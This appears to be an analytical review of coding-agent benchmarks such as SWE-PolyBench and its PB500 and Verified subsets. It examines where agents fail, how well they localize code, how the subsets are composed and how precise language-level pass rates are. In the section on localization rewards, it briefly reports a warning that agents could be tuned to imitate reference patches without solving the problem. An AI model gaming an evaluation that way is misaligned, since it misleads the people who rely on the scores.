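On SWE-bench Verified, 60–69% of these models' failures in SWE-agent and OpenHands come after they have edited the right functions. This is the paper's main claim, and it holds only for that benchmark. On PolyBench Verified the share is less than a third, and most failed runs never opened enough of the right files or never saw enough of the right functions, so localization remains a major obstacle there. With all seven models included, only 19.3% of SWE-agent's failures on PolyBench Verified are Edit-Quality failures.

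Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to find code in multilingual repositories. They also write that Search is the most common failure on PolyBench Verified for every model in SWE-agent except GPT-5, but their table shows this for only three of the seven models. Read failures are the most common for GPT-5 and both Qwen3-Coder models, and Edit-Quality failures are the most common for GPT-5-mini.

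Part of the difference may come from the measurement. The researchers take the names of changed functions from patch headers, which usually name a function above the edited lines, not necessarily the one that changed. If this method is less accurate for JavaScript or TypeScript, an agent could read the right function and still get a Read failure.

Kim and colleagues give pass rates for SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5 in SWE-agent solved 66.0% of the tasks. For PolyBench Verified they give only counts of failed runs, which leave out runs that produced no usable record. From these counts, GPT-5 solved at most 46% of the 382 tasks in SWE-agent (208 recorded failures), 47% in OpenHands (202) and 37% in LiveSWEAgent (239).

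### What goes wrong after the agent finds the code

In a "Coherence Collapse" run, an agent reaches the right code and then undoes or abandons its progress. Such runs account for 39.7% of SWE-agent's 914 Edit-Quality failures on SWE-bench Verified. In most of them, the agent edited the right file at least three times without keeping a useful change. In 97 others, it wrote something close to the gold patch and later spoiled it.

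In one of those 97 runs, GPT-5 was fixing legends in the plotting library Matplotlib. It made the correct change to an import at step 48, then added another edit at step 70 that broke the repair. In five runs, an intermediate edit matched the gold patch exactly, and all five edits passed when Kim and colleagues submitted them to the SWE-bench tests. These runs show that agents sometimes throw away a correct solution, though they are only five of 914 failures.

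The evidence for PolyBench Verified is weaker. The researchers call Coherence Collapse the largest category there too, at 32.3%, but their table gives 33.9% for semantic errors, in which the agent edits the right place with the wrong logic. They classify 455 Edit-Quality failures, but their table of failure stages implies only about 379. Their examples of PolyBench failures include tasks from Django, a SWE-bench project that SWE-PolyBench excludes. Some SWE-bench runs may be in the PolyBench sample, so the breakdown by language (from 26.4% in Python to 42.1% in JavaScript) is unreliable until someone checks the data.

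The Edit-Quality category also includes failures where the agent edited only some of the right functions. In the earlier shop example, an agent that changes `total` and `apply_discount` but misses `tax_for` has edited two of the three right functions. If its patch fails, TRAJEVAL still counts this as an Edit-Quality failure. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the share of Edit-Quality failures among the stronger models in SWE-agent falls to 53–59% on SWE-bench Verified.

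On PolyBench Verified, 16.9% of the runs classed as Edit-Quality failures changed the wrong function in the right file, and another 8.6% never edited the right file. These two subcategories seem to contradict the category's definition, which should exclude such runs.

### Reading the right code

*CONTEXTBENCH*, which scores which code an agent reads, started with 4,497 candidate tasks, including all 500 from PB500. It removed duplicates and favoured tasks that few agents had solved or that required edits scattered across many files. The 1,136 remaining tasks probably include some from PB500, but the main results combine tasks from all sources.

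The results below are for a 500-task subset. A block is a definition such as a class or function, and all figures are percentages.

| Agent and model | File recall | File precision | Block recall | Block precision | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 63.1 | 44.9 | 53.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 68.2 | 70.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | 47.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Devstral 2 | 66.0 | 69.3 | 47.8 | 57.6 | 40.2 |
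| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 | 75.2 | 39.3 | 63.2 | 36.4 |
| Prometheus, GPT-5 | 71.7 | 33.6 | 64.6 | 25.8 | 51.2 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 72.6 | 53.7 | 62.5 | 31.2 | 49.0 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 73.3 | 40.0 | 50.5 | 28.3 | 49.0 |
| Agentless, GPT-5 | 60.9 | 35.2 | 32.8 | 34.4 | 45.2 |

The four models tested in mini-SWE-agent rank in the same order by file recall as by pass rate. Precision does not match pass rate in this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the smallest amount of irrelevant code and solved the fewest tasks, while Prometheus, an agent that searches a graph of the repository, had the lowest precision but the highest pass rate with GPT-5. Missing necessary code therefore seems to do more harm than reading unnecessary code.

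In the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 have higher precision than recall for both files and blocks, which doesn't support one of the paper's main findings, that all the models favour recall over precision. The paper's finding that elaborate agents don't reliably find code better than a simple one is better supported. With GPT-5, the command-line agent mini-SWE-agent has better file precision than all four more complex agents, and only Prometheus has higher block recall, by a small margin.

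Agents also read relevant code without using it. Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. The drop from relevant code inspected to relevant code used was 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. The last two also had the lowest pass rates. The measure relies on the agents' own lists, so a model that is bad at making them could look worse than it is.

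*CONTEXTBENCH* also tested whether its reference answers depend too much on a single developer's patch. For 82 tasks, the researchers separately identified the code needed for two different patches that both passed the tests. The two sets overlapped by 95% on average, which suggests that different solutions often require reading the same code.

### Does better localization cause more success?

Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Code Isn't Memory* by changing only an agent's search tools. Their agent, SuperCoder, can search an index of the repository by meaning, by exact words and by which functions call each other. They ran it on Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the index, three times per task, on 91 tasks from PolyBench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of software tasks.

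Localization here is the share of tasks in which at least one right file was among the first five files the agent targeted. With the index, this share rose from 44.3% to 84.5%, while the pass rate rose from 41.9% to 50.4%, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.003).

Localization nearly doubled, but the pass rate rose by only about a fifth. In Python, the localization score rose from 42.4% to 82.9%, but the pass rate only from 45.5% to 47.6%. One reason may be that the localization score depends on how quickly an agent finds the right file. An agent without the index that reached the right file on its tenth try counted as a miss, although it still had plenty of time to repair the code. The index reduced the average number of turns from 36 to 28.

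The experiment is good evidence that finding code sooner can help, but weak evidence about SWE-PolyBench. The paper doesn't separate the results by benchmark, and it wrongly lists Go, the language of 34 of the 91 tasks, as a SWE-PolyBench language. None of the tasks are in JavaScript or TypeScript. On the 20 Java tasks, which the researchers attribute to PolyBench Verified, the pass rate rose from 53.3% to 60.0%, a gain of little more than one task per run. The researchers are also from the company that makes SuperCoder. OpenCode, an unrelated agent that relies on ordinary text search, reached 75.3% localization and a 45.3% pass rate, and neither figure differs significantly from SuperCoder's result with the index.

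In a related experiment on SWE-bench Verified, Kim and colleagues told GPT-5 that a file was relevant whenever it opened one that the gold patch changes. This raised its pass rate by 4.6 percentage points. The small gain makes sense if GPT-5 usually finds the right file in that benchmark without the hint, as their stage analysis suggests. The hint might help more on PolyBench Verified, but they didn't test it there.

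Another 2026 benchmark, SWE-Explore, treats searching a repository as a separate task. According to Bhola and colleagues, it takes its reference answers from recorded agent runs, so its scores need not depend on one developer's edits.

### Localization as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and learns from a numerical reward. If that reward depends only on tests, a model that finds the fault but fails to fix it gets no credit. A localization score could give it partial credit, which is appealing on a benchmark where agents fail most tasks.

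*CONTEXTBENCH* proposes using its annotations to reward agents for intermediate steps, but only evaluates existing models. Rashid and colleagues also use their localization scores only for evaluation. Bhola and colleagues improve an agent by changing its tools, and Kim and colleagues by giving it hints while it works, rather than through training. None of the four papers trains a model with SWE-PolyBench's localization scores as a reward.

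Kim and colleagues cite two 2026 projects that are closer to this idea. Ma and colleagues compare example runs with the reference patch to train a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a run. Dihan and Khan train a smaller one on SWE-bench. Kim and colleagues present their method as an evaluation tool, not a training signal, and warn that developers could tune agents to imitate the reference patch without solving the problem.

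If node recall were the only reward, Aider-PB on Mistral-Large would score about as well in Python as the best agents, though it solves far fewer tasks. Adding precision to the reward would discourage indiscriminate editing, but it would also penalize correct repairs in places the developer didn't change.

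## How do the two smaller subsets differ from the full benchmark?

Java and Python make up a much larger share of the tasks in PB500 and PolyBench Verified than in the full benchmark. For that reason alone, an agent will usually score higher on the subsets. AWS offers PB500 for "rapid experimentation", while PolyBench Verified is supposed to contain only tasks that an agent can fairly be expected to solve.

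### What PB500 contains

PB500 has 125 tasks per language, which covers 76% of the full set's Java tasks and 63% of its Python tasks, but only 17% of its TypeScript tasks and 12% of its JavaScript tasks. Rashid and colleagues drew tasks from all 21 repositories and say they kept the full set's proportions. This can only be true within each language, because taking equal numbers per language changes the overall proportions.

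The paper describes the mix of task types in three ways that can't all be true.

| Part of the paper | Bug fixes | Feature requests | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview ("same task category distribution" as the full set) | about 373 | about 110 | about 15 |
| Description of the sampling | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Table of task types | 255 (51.0%) | 184 (36.8%) | 61 (12.2%) |

The overview contradicts the researchers' statement that they increased the share of feature requests and refactoring. The sampling as described would require 100 refactoring tasks, but the full set contains only 62, so the table is the most credible of the three. One plausible explanation is that 200, 200 and 100 were targets, and that the researchers filled the gap with bug fixes when they ran out of refactoring tasks. In that case, PB500 contains all but one of the benchmark's refactoring tasks, and running the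 full set would barely change an agent's refactoring score.

The data file may also have changed since the researchers wrote the paper. The file history of Amazon Science's *SWE-PolyBench_500* shows a new upload around August 2025, about four months after the first, with no note on what changed. The file has a column for task type, so users can count the current mix. A new PB500 score is directly comparable with one from April 2025 only if both runs used the same tasks.

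PB500 tasks require changes to an average of 5.85 classes and functions, compared with 3.28 in the full set. Most of the difference comes from the language mix, since the full set's average would be 5.06 if its four languages counted equally. The rest comes from which tasks the researchers picked within each language.

The paper also says that PB500 tasks change more files than tasks in the full benchmark, 3.2 on average compared with 2.6, but the 3.2 is probably wrong. The same table gives averages of 2.1 files for Python, 2.7 for Java, 3.6 for JavaScript and 1.9 for TypeScript. PB500 has 125 tasks per language, so its overall average must be the simple average of those four numbers, which is also 2.6. Either the overall average or at least one of the language figures is a mistake.

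### Why agents score higher on PB500

JavaScript and TypeScript tasks make up 83% of the full set but only half of PB500, so they count for less in PB500's overall pass rate. The table shows an estimate of the effect, calculated by averaging each agent's four language pass rates on the full set with equal weights. It covers all nine agents on the April 2025 leaderboard that Rashid and colleagues published. All figures are percentages.

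| Agent and base model | Full set | Full set, languages weighted equally | PB500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer Agent | 22.6 | 25.1 | 25.0 |
| Aider-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| SWE-agent-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.2 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| Aider-PB, DeepSeek R1 | 11.5 | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| Aider-PB, Claude Haiku | 9.9 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Agentless-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.8 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
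| Aider-PB, Llama 3.3 70B | 6.0 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Aider-PB, Mistral-Large | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Aider-PB, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 5.3 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Every agent scores higher on PB500 than on the full set. Averaging an agent's full-set scores across the four languages with equal weight predicts its PB500 score to within 1.2 percentage points, and the errors across agents average almost zero. The higher scores therefore come from the language mix, and an agent that scores 14% on the full set and then 16% on PB500 has not improved.

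PB500's larger share of feature requests and refactoring tasks doesn't explain its higher pass rates. If Aider-PB on Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its full-set pass rate for each task type, it would score 14.2% on PB500's mix of tasks, nearly the same as its actual full-set score. By the same calculation, Agentless-PB, which is weak on feature requests, would fall from 7.8% to 6.8%.

SWE-agent-PB solved 77 PB500 tasks, about six more than equal weighting predicts, which is the largest gap between prediction and result. Refactoring may account for some of the extra tasks, because SWE-agent-PB did unusually well on the few refactoring tasks in the full set, and PB500 seems to contain nearly all of those. But the gap is smaller than one standard error, so chance alone could explain it.

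The gap between agents also depends on which set is used. When both run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Aider-PB leads SWE-agent-PB by 3.9 points on the full set but by only one point, or five tasks, on PB500. A team that ran only PB500 would have little reason to prefer either agent.

The overall scores match closely, but the scores for individual languages differ more. JavaScript has the lowest pass rate for eight of the nine agents in the full set, while TypeScript has the lowest for eight of the nine in PB500.

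| Agent | JavaScript, full set | JavaScript, PB500 | TypeScript, full set | TypeScript, PB500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer Agent | 20.9% | 21.6% | 21.7% | 16.0% |
| Aider-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| Aider-PB, DeepSeek R1 | 10.1% | 13.6% | 11.5% | 7.2% |
| SWE-agent-PB, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.5% | 9.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |

Averaged across the nine agents, the JavaScript rate is 1.8 points higher on PB500 than on the full benchmark, and the TypeScript rate is 3.0 points lower. The researchers may simply have drawn easier JavaScript tasks and harder TypeScript ones. The agreement between agents isn't strong evidence of another cause, because they all attempted the same 125 tasks in each language. Java rates change by at most 1.5 points, which makes sense because PB500 includes three-quarters of the Java tasks. The full benchmark is the better guide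 to whether JavaScript or TypeScript was harder for these agents, because it has far more tasks in both.

### Who checked PolyBench Verified?

PolyBench Verified has 69 tasks in Java, 100 in JavaScript, 100 in TypeScript and 113 in Python, according to the dataset card by Rashid and colleagues. Python is the second-smallest language in the full set but the largest here, with 30% of the tasks. With this mix of languages, Aider-PB on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pass 16.7% of the tasks if it kept its full-set pass rate in each language, even if the checking had removed no bad tasks. So a higher score on PolyBench Verified than on the full set doesn't by itself show that the checking worked.

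The dataset card calls the subset verified but doesn't explain who checked the tasks, how many people looked at each one, or what they had to decide. The paper predates the subset, so it doesn't cover this either. The subset has the same data columns as the full set, with no annotator ratings or comments.

OpenAI published much more about SWE-bench Verified, for which three developers reviewed each task. They rated the issue description and the tests separately on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 counted as a serious objection. Annotators first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's team had already labelled. OpenAI instructed them to look at the pull request and the code, but to judge the issue only by its text. They weren't allowed to follow links or read the discussion below the issue, because an agent wouldn't see those either.

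OpenAI also released the SWE-bench Verified annotators' ratings and instructions. Users can therefore read the verdicts on a task, apply a stricter cut-off, or separate easy tasks from hard ones using the annotators' estimates of how long each would take (under 15 minutes for 196 tasks and over an hour for 45). Users of PolyBench Verified would have to repeat the annotation to do any of this.

Three ratings per task didn't catch every flaw in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI once estimated that 5–10% of its tasks were flawed, and has since labelled the whole benchmark flawed. PolyBench Verified may have had equally careful reviewers, but the published material doesn't show whether it did.

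We can't tell how strict the checking was from the number of tasks that survived. PolyBench Verified contains 57% of the full set's Python tasks and 42% of its Java tasks. If the annotators reviewed every task in those two languages, they rejected about half, somewhat less than the 68% that OpenAI discarded. But if they started from PB500, they kept 113 of 125 Python tasks and 69 of 125 Java tasks, which would suggest that most of the Python tasks were sound and many of the Java tasks were flawed. The round counts of 100 each for JavaScript and TypeScript look like quotas, so they are even weaker evidence of how many tasks failed the check.

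### Why the published totals differ

Amazon has given the size of PolyBench Verified as 394, 385 and 382 tasks. The current number is 382, which matches both the sum of the four language counts and the number of rows Amazon Science listed on Hugging Face in December 2025. However, 394 still appears on the dataset card, even though the language counts there add up to 382, and on the card for the full set.

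The count fell from 385 to 382 with the removal of three Java tasks, which reduced that language's total from 72 to 69. Two were duplicates. The third had flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on the same code, and Amazon Science removed it in September 2025. These removals improve the benchmark because a duplicate counts one problem twice and a flaky test can fail a correct patch. Amazon doesn't explain the nine-task difference between 394 and 385.

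The September change also corrected some outdated tasks that stayed in the set. The same agent may therefore score slightly differently before and after the change, so a published result should state the date or version of the data as well as the number of tasks.

### How precise are scores on the subsets?

A pass rate measured on fewer tasks has a larger random error. The table gives the number of tasks and, in brackets, the standard error in percentage points for an agent that solves half of them. The error is largest at a pass rate of 50% and is about 13% smaller at 25%.

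| Language | Full set | PB500 | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 165 (3.9) | 125 (4.5) | 69 (6.0) |
| JavaScript | 1,017 (1.6) | 125 (4.5) | 100 (5.0) |
| TypeScript | 729 (1.9) | 125 (4.5) | 100 (5.0) |
| Python | 199 (3.5) | 125 (4.5) | 113 (4.7) |
| All | 2,110 (1.1) | 500 (2.2) | 382 (2.6) |

Overall scores on the subsets are fairly precise, but scores for individual languages aren't. If an agent solves half of the 69 Java tasks in PolyBench Verified, the 95% confidence interval for its true Java rate runs from 38% to 62%. When one agent's Java and Python rates are both near 50% on this subset, the difference between them has a standard error of 7.6 points, so a gap of less than about 15 points (two standard errors) could easily be due to chance.

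Two agents can be compared more precisely when they attempt the same tasks, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference. Suppose agent A solves 35 of the 69 Java tasks and agent B solves 32, including 30 that A also solves. Then A alone solves five and B alone solves two, and A's lead is 4.3 percentage points with a standard error of 3.8. Someone who had only the two totals and treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 8.5, so it helps if developers publish results for each task.

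*The Recall Trap* (2026) shows that an experiment planned around 500 SWE-PolyBench tasks can still run short of usable ones. It tests whether a search tool tuned to find as much relevant code as possible makes a model solve fewer issues when there is only room for a fixed amount of code. The multilingual part was meant to run two models on the 500 tasks, giving 1,000 task-model pairs, but a check on the gold patches left only 617. The smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect rose from the planned 2.8 points to 3.6, and the result across languages was too small to count as confirmation.

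The 3.6 points come from a simple rule. Let *n* be the number of comparisons and *d* the number in which only one of the two methods succeeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be about

$$2.8 \times \frac{\sqrt{d}}{n}.$$

*The Recall Trap* reported disagreement on 62 of 617 tasks, or about a tenth. If two agents disagreed at the same rate on PolyBench Verified, their overall scores would have to differ by 4.5 points for the difference to be reliably detected. The required difference would be nearly 11 points on Verified's Java tasks alone and 1.9 points on the full benchmark.

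Missing runs can also shift scores, and the standard error doesn't account for this. In the OpenHands experiments by Kim and colleagues, the statistics on tool use cover all 382 tasks for some models but only 365 for one. An agent that solved 191 tasks would score 50.0% out of 382 and 52.3% out of 365, a difference almost as large as the standard error. SWE-bench Verified has the same problem on a smaller scale, since Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on only the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch AI could validate on its own machines.

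## Is the Python advantage an effect of the language, and does it persist in newer agents?

Python had the highest pass rate in all eight runs of April 2025, but those runs can't show that the language itself was the reason. The tasks in each language come from only four to six projects, so a language may have a high pass rate because its projects are easy. Newer agents have hardly any published SWE-PolyBench scores by language. On other benchmarks from 2026, Python sometimes leads clearly, sometimes ties with JavaScript and sometimes falls far behind Java.

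### Amazon's explanation

Rashid and colleagues considered whether tasks are more complex in some languages. They suggested that pass rates also depend on how much of each language the models saw in pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text and code. The table compares Aider-PB's pass rates with Claude 3.5 Sonnet against several traits of the tasks and projects.

| | Python | Java | JavaScript | TypeScript |
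|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 24.1% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| Classes and functions changed per task | 5.76 | 9.81 | 2.60 | 2.06 |
| Files changed per task | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Files per repository | 1,928 | 2,421 | 3,707 | 8,946 |
| Aider-PB's file recall | 58.2% | 41.7% | 37.1% | 33.3% |

The size of the changes can't explain how the languages rank by pass rate. Java has the largest changes and TypeScript the smallest, yet Java has a higher pass rate than TypeScript. Python has the highest pass rate and the second-largest changes. Larger changes may still lower pass rates within each language. Adjusting for the number of changed classes and functions would probably widen Python's lead over JavaScript.

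The pretraining explanation is plausible, but *SWE-PolyBench* doesn't test it. Model developers rarely publish the mix of languages in their training data. JavaScript is one of the most common languages in public code, so the amount of code alone would not explain why it came last in seven of the eight runs. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), a later multilingual benchmark, gives the same explanation for why models do better in Python and Java than in Go and C++, also without testing it.

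Two of the April 2025 runs roughly show the effect of further training, since one used Llama 3.3 70B and the other used a version of it that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. In Aider-PB, DeepSeek's version solved 25 Python tasks compared with Llama's 22, but only 87 tasks in the other three languages combined, compared with Llama's 105. Further training may have shifted the model's strengths towards Python, though these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

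### How large are the gaps?

To compare two languages, you need the standard error of the difference between their pass rates. If the two sets of tasks are independent, it is

$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}.$$

For Python and JavaScript, this gives √(3.05² + 1.04²), or about 3.2 percentage points. The table shows the results for Aider-PB on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
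|---|---|---|---|
| Python over JavaScript | 11.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Python over TypeScript | 11.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Python over Java | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Java over TypeScript | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

Python's lead over JavaScript and TypeScript clearly exceeds the usual threshold of about two standard errors, its lead over Java is close to that threshold, and Java's lead over TypeScript could easily be due to chance.

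Amazon's argument about complexity relies on that last comparison. Java's lead is larger with the other two agents, at 2.0 standard errors for SWE-agent-PB and 2.4 for Agentless-PB, but all three agents attempted the same tasks, so their results aren't independent. Even a tie would support the argument, because the average Java patch changes many more classes and functions, and Java would be expected to rank lower if complexity decided the ranking.

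### Why a few projects make the ranking less certain

The calculation above treats every task as separate evidence about a language, but tasks from one project share the same code layout, test style and build system. An agent that can't handle one project's unusual folder structure may fail dozens of tasks for the same reason.

Statisticians describe this similarity with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if tasks from one project are no more alike than tasks from different projects, and 1 if an agent always solves either all or none of a project's tasks. With *m* tasks per project, the standard error grows by a factor of

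$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

SWE-PolyBench averages 33 tasks per project in Python, 28 in Java and 254 in JavaScript. Nobody has published *ρ* for it, so the next table shows results for Aider-PB on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under several assumed values.

| Assumed *ρ* | Growth in Python's standard error | Growth in JavaScript's standard error | Python over JavaScript, in standard errors | Python over Java, in standard errors |
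|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 times | 1.9 times | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 times | 3.7 times | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.10 | 2.1 times | 5.1 times | 1.4 | 1.0 |

A correlation of 0.05 between results on tasks from the same project is enough to make Python's lead over JavaScript statistically insignificant. At that correlation, the 1,017 JavaScript tasks provide about as much information as 74 tasks from 74 different projects. The formula probably understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that every project supplies the same number of tasks. With ten projects in the comparison, the threshold for significance also rises from about 2 standard errors to 2.3.

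These standard errors matter if you want to know how agents handle JavaScript in general, but the original ones are appropriate if you only want to know about these four projects.

*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) shows how much a single project can affect a pass rate. Its researchers ran the same agent, based on a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters, on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the Java tasks of ByteDance's Multi-SWE-bench. The log-processing program Logstash supplied 38 of the 128 Java tasks. The agent solved none of the 38, and 32 of them were not solved by any other agent in the comparison either. Leaving out Logstash would raise the agent's Java pass rate by 42%. JavaScript in SWE-PolyBench is at least as exposed to this problem, because its tasks come from only four projects, so at least one project must supply a quarter or more of them.

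### Do agents work better in Python?

Developers had tested all three open agents mainly on Python tasks before Amazon adapted them, so the agents' design may explain part of Python's lead. The runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet support this, because only the agent changes while the model and tasks stay the same.

| Agent | Python tasks solved | JavaScript tasks solved | Python pass rate divided by JavaScript pass rate |
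|---|---|---|---|
| Aider-PB | 48 | 128 | 1.9 |
| Agentless-PB | 40 | 73 | 2.8 |
| SWE-agent-PB | 48 | 66 | 3.7 |

Aider-PB solved almost twice as many JavaScript tasks as SWE-agent-PB using the same model, so the model's training can't explain the difference. Aider began as a general programming assistant, while SWE-agent was developed around SWE-bench, which may be why SWE-agent's performance drops more outside Python.

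Amazon's removal of checks from Aider and Agentless is a weaker explanation for the Python advantage. Amazon seems to have removed them for Python too, so the removal shouldn't have favored Python. SWE-agent-PB could still run tests, yet it had the largest gap between Python and the other languages.

Its installation problems on 129 tasks don't explain the gap either. Even if all of them were JavaScript tasks and it failed every one, leaving them out would raise its JavaScript pass rate only from 6.5% to 7.4%.

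### Finding the code

Project size is another possible cause. The Python repositories have the fewest files on average, followed by Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, and Aider-PB's file recall falls in the same order. With only four languages, this could be a coincidence. The file counts also include images and documentation.

Dividing Aider-PB's pass rate by its file recall gives 0.41 for Python, 0.38 for Java, 0.34 for JavaScript and 0.39 for TypeScript. These ratios are much closer together than the pass rates. Much of Python's lead therefore seems to arise when the agent looks for the right file, before it writes a repair. This is more consistent with large projects or weak search tools than with a model that writes poor JavaScript. The pattern is less clear for SWE-agent-PB, whose ratio falls from 0.40 in Python to 0.24 in JavaScript.

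Kim and colleagues' results on PolyBench Verified are consistent with this, since newer models often failed there before they had seen the right functions. But their main comparison is with SWE-bench Verified, which differs in both languages and projects, so it can't separate the effects of the two either.

### Tests and build tools

Differences in test suites can also create a gap between languages. Grading is all-or-nothing, so an agent has more chances to fail on a project with more tests. If a patch had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking each existing test, it would pass all the tests about 90% of the time in a suite of 100, but only about 37% of the time in a suite of 1,000. Real failures tend to occur together, so the effect would be smaller in practice.

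The kind of test also matters. Prettier, one of the JavaScript projects that Amazon considered, puts code into a standard format. Tests for a formatter often compare its entire output with a stored copy, so one misplaced line break can make a test fail. A test that checks a single number in a Python library is less strict. The SWE-PolyBench paper doesn't report the number of tests per language, but anyone could count them from the dataset, which lists each task's tests.

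*SWE-Nexus* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for this effect from a different kind of benchmark. The researchers remove the contents of functions from working projects and ask agents to restore the missing behaviour from a written description. The benchmark has 100 tasks in each of six languages, and the researchers ran 12 models in each of three agents. Alongside the usual pass rate, they calculate a partial score that gives credit for each test an agent passes, weighted by the amount of code behind that test.

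The table shows averages over all 36 combinations for SWE-PolyBench's four languages.

| Language | Pass rate | Partial score | Median number of test results checked per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 37% | 53% | 14 |
| TypeScript | 19% | 46% | 25 |
| Python | 15% | 41% | 26 |
| JavaScript | 13% | 49% | 21 |

Java's pass rate is almost three times JavaScript's, but their partial scores differ by only four points. The agents restored much of the JavaScript code but still failed at least one test. Java tasks have fewer test results to check, which probably explains part of Java's lead. The number of results can't be the only cause, because Go has a median of nine results per task and an average pass rate of 16.5%.

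Build tools create another difference. *Kozuchi Agent* labels 25% of its Java failures `no_fix_test_results`, which seems to mean that the harness recorded no test results after the patch. This label doesn't appear in its Python breakdown. The agent's edits also succeeded slightly less often in Java than in Python (96.9% compared with 99.8%), although it divided its work between stages in much the same way. A low Java score can therefore reflect problems running the project as well as mistakes in the code.

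Badly specified tasks may also be more common in some languages. *SWE-rebench V2* compared clean tasks with tasks that a model had flagged for problems such as overly narrow tests. The two groups had a similar mix of languages and patch sizes, but GLM-4.7 solved 28% of the clean tasks on its first attempt and only 4% of the flagged ones. A language with more flawed tasks would therefore look much harder than it is. As of April 2025, nobody had checked SWE-PolyBench's tasks by hand.

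### Later scores on SWE-PolyBench

For Amazon Q Developer Agent, the company's own entry from April 2025, Rashid and colleagues list the following pass rates.

| Task set | Overall | Python | Java | TypeScript | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 22.6% | 31.2% | 26.7% | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| PB500 | 25.0% | 36.0% | 26.4% | 16.0% | 21.6% |

Python still leads, but by less in relative terms. Compared with Aider-PB on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amazon Q solved 29% more Python tasks, 66% more JavaScript tasks, 66% more TypeScript tasks and 69% more Java tasks. Amazon Q's Python score on the full set is 4.5 points above its Java score, or about one standard error. The gap is 9.6 points on PB500, so its size depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. A better agent may reduce the gap, but this is a single agent, and the leaderboard doesn't list its base model or link to records of its runs.

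The leaderboard still had no newer entry in late October 2025. Kim and colleagues did later runs, but their paper gives no PolyBench Verified pass rates by language. As of early October 2026, no frontier model released in 2026 appears to have published SWE-PolyBench pass rates for all four languages.

The closest result comes from a code-search experiment by Bhola and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher on Java (60.0%) than on Python (47.6%) in a mixed collection of tasks. But its 20 Java tasks are far too few to show that the Python advantage has disappeared.

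### Other benchmarks from 2026

Other benchmarks have tested newer models in several languages. Their tasks differ from SWE-PolyBench's, but their results can show whether Python leads more generally. The first two rows of this table repeat the SWE-PolyBench results for comparison.

| Benchmark and agents | Python | Java | JavaScript | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-PolyBench, Aider-PB on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.1% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
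| SWE-PolyBench, Amazon Q Developer Agent | 31.2% | 26.7% | 20.9% | 21.7% |
| APEX-SWE, average of 11 models | 27.3% | 10.0% | No tasks | 12.1% |
| SWE-rebench V2, average of 7 models | 24.0% | Not tested | 23.7% | Not tested |
| SWE-Nexus, average of 36 combinations | 15.3% | 37.1% | 12.7% | 18.8% |

The strongest support for a Python advantage comes from *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026). It reports results by language for 100 tasks in which an agent investigates a failure in running software by reading its logs and developers' messages, and eight of the 11 models did best in Python. The researchers attribute this to feedback while the program runs, since an agent can execute imperfect Python code, read the error and try again.

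That explanation doesn't fit all of their results. C++ code has to compile before it runs, yet the models solved 20.0% of the C++ tasks, twice their rate in Java. According to Kottamasu and colleagues, the only ten Java tasks all use Halo, a web-publishing platform, so the low Java average may reflect Halo's difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on these tasks, solved 30.0% of the Java tasks and only 16.0% of the 25 TypeScript tasks.

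*SWE-rebench V2* provides the best comparison of Python and JavaScript because it depends least on a few projects. It ran each model three times on 60 tasks per language, drawn at random from a collection covering 3,617 repositories. On average, the models scored nearly the same in Python and JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Python (36.1% compared with 26.7%), but the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b did slightly better in JavaScript. The near tie could mean that newer models have caught up in JavaScript, or that SWE-PolyBench happened to include difficult JavaScript projects.

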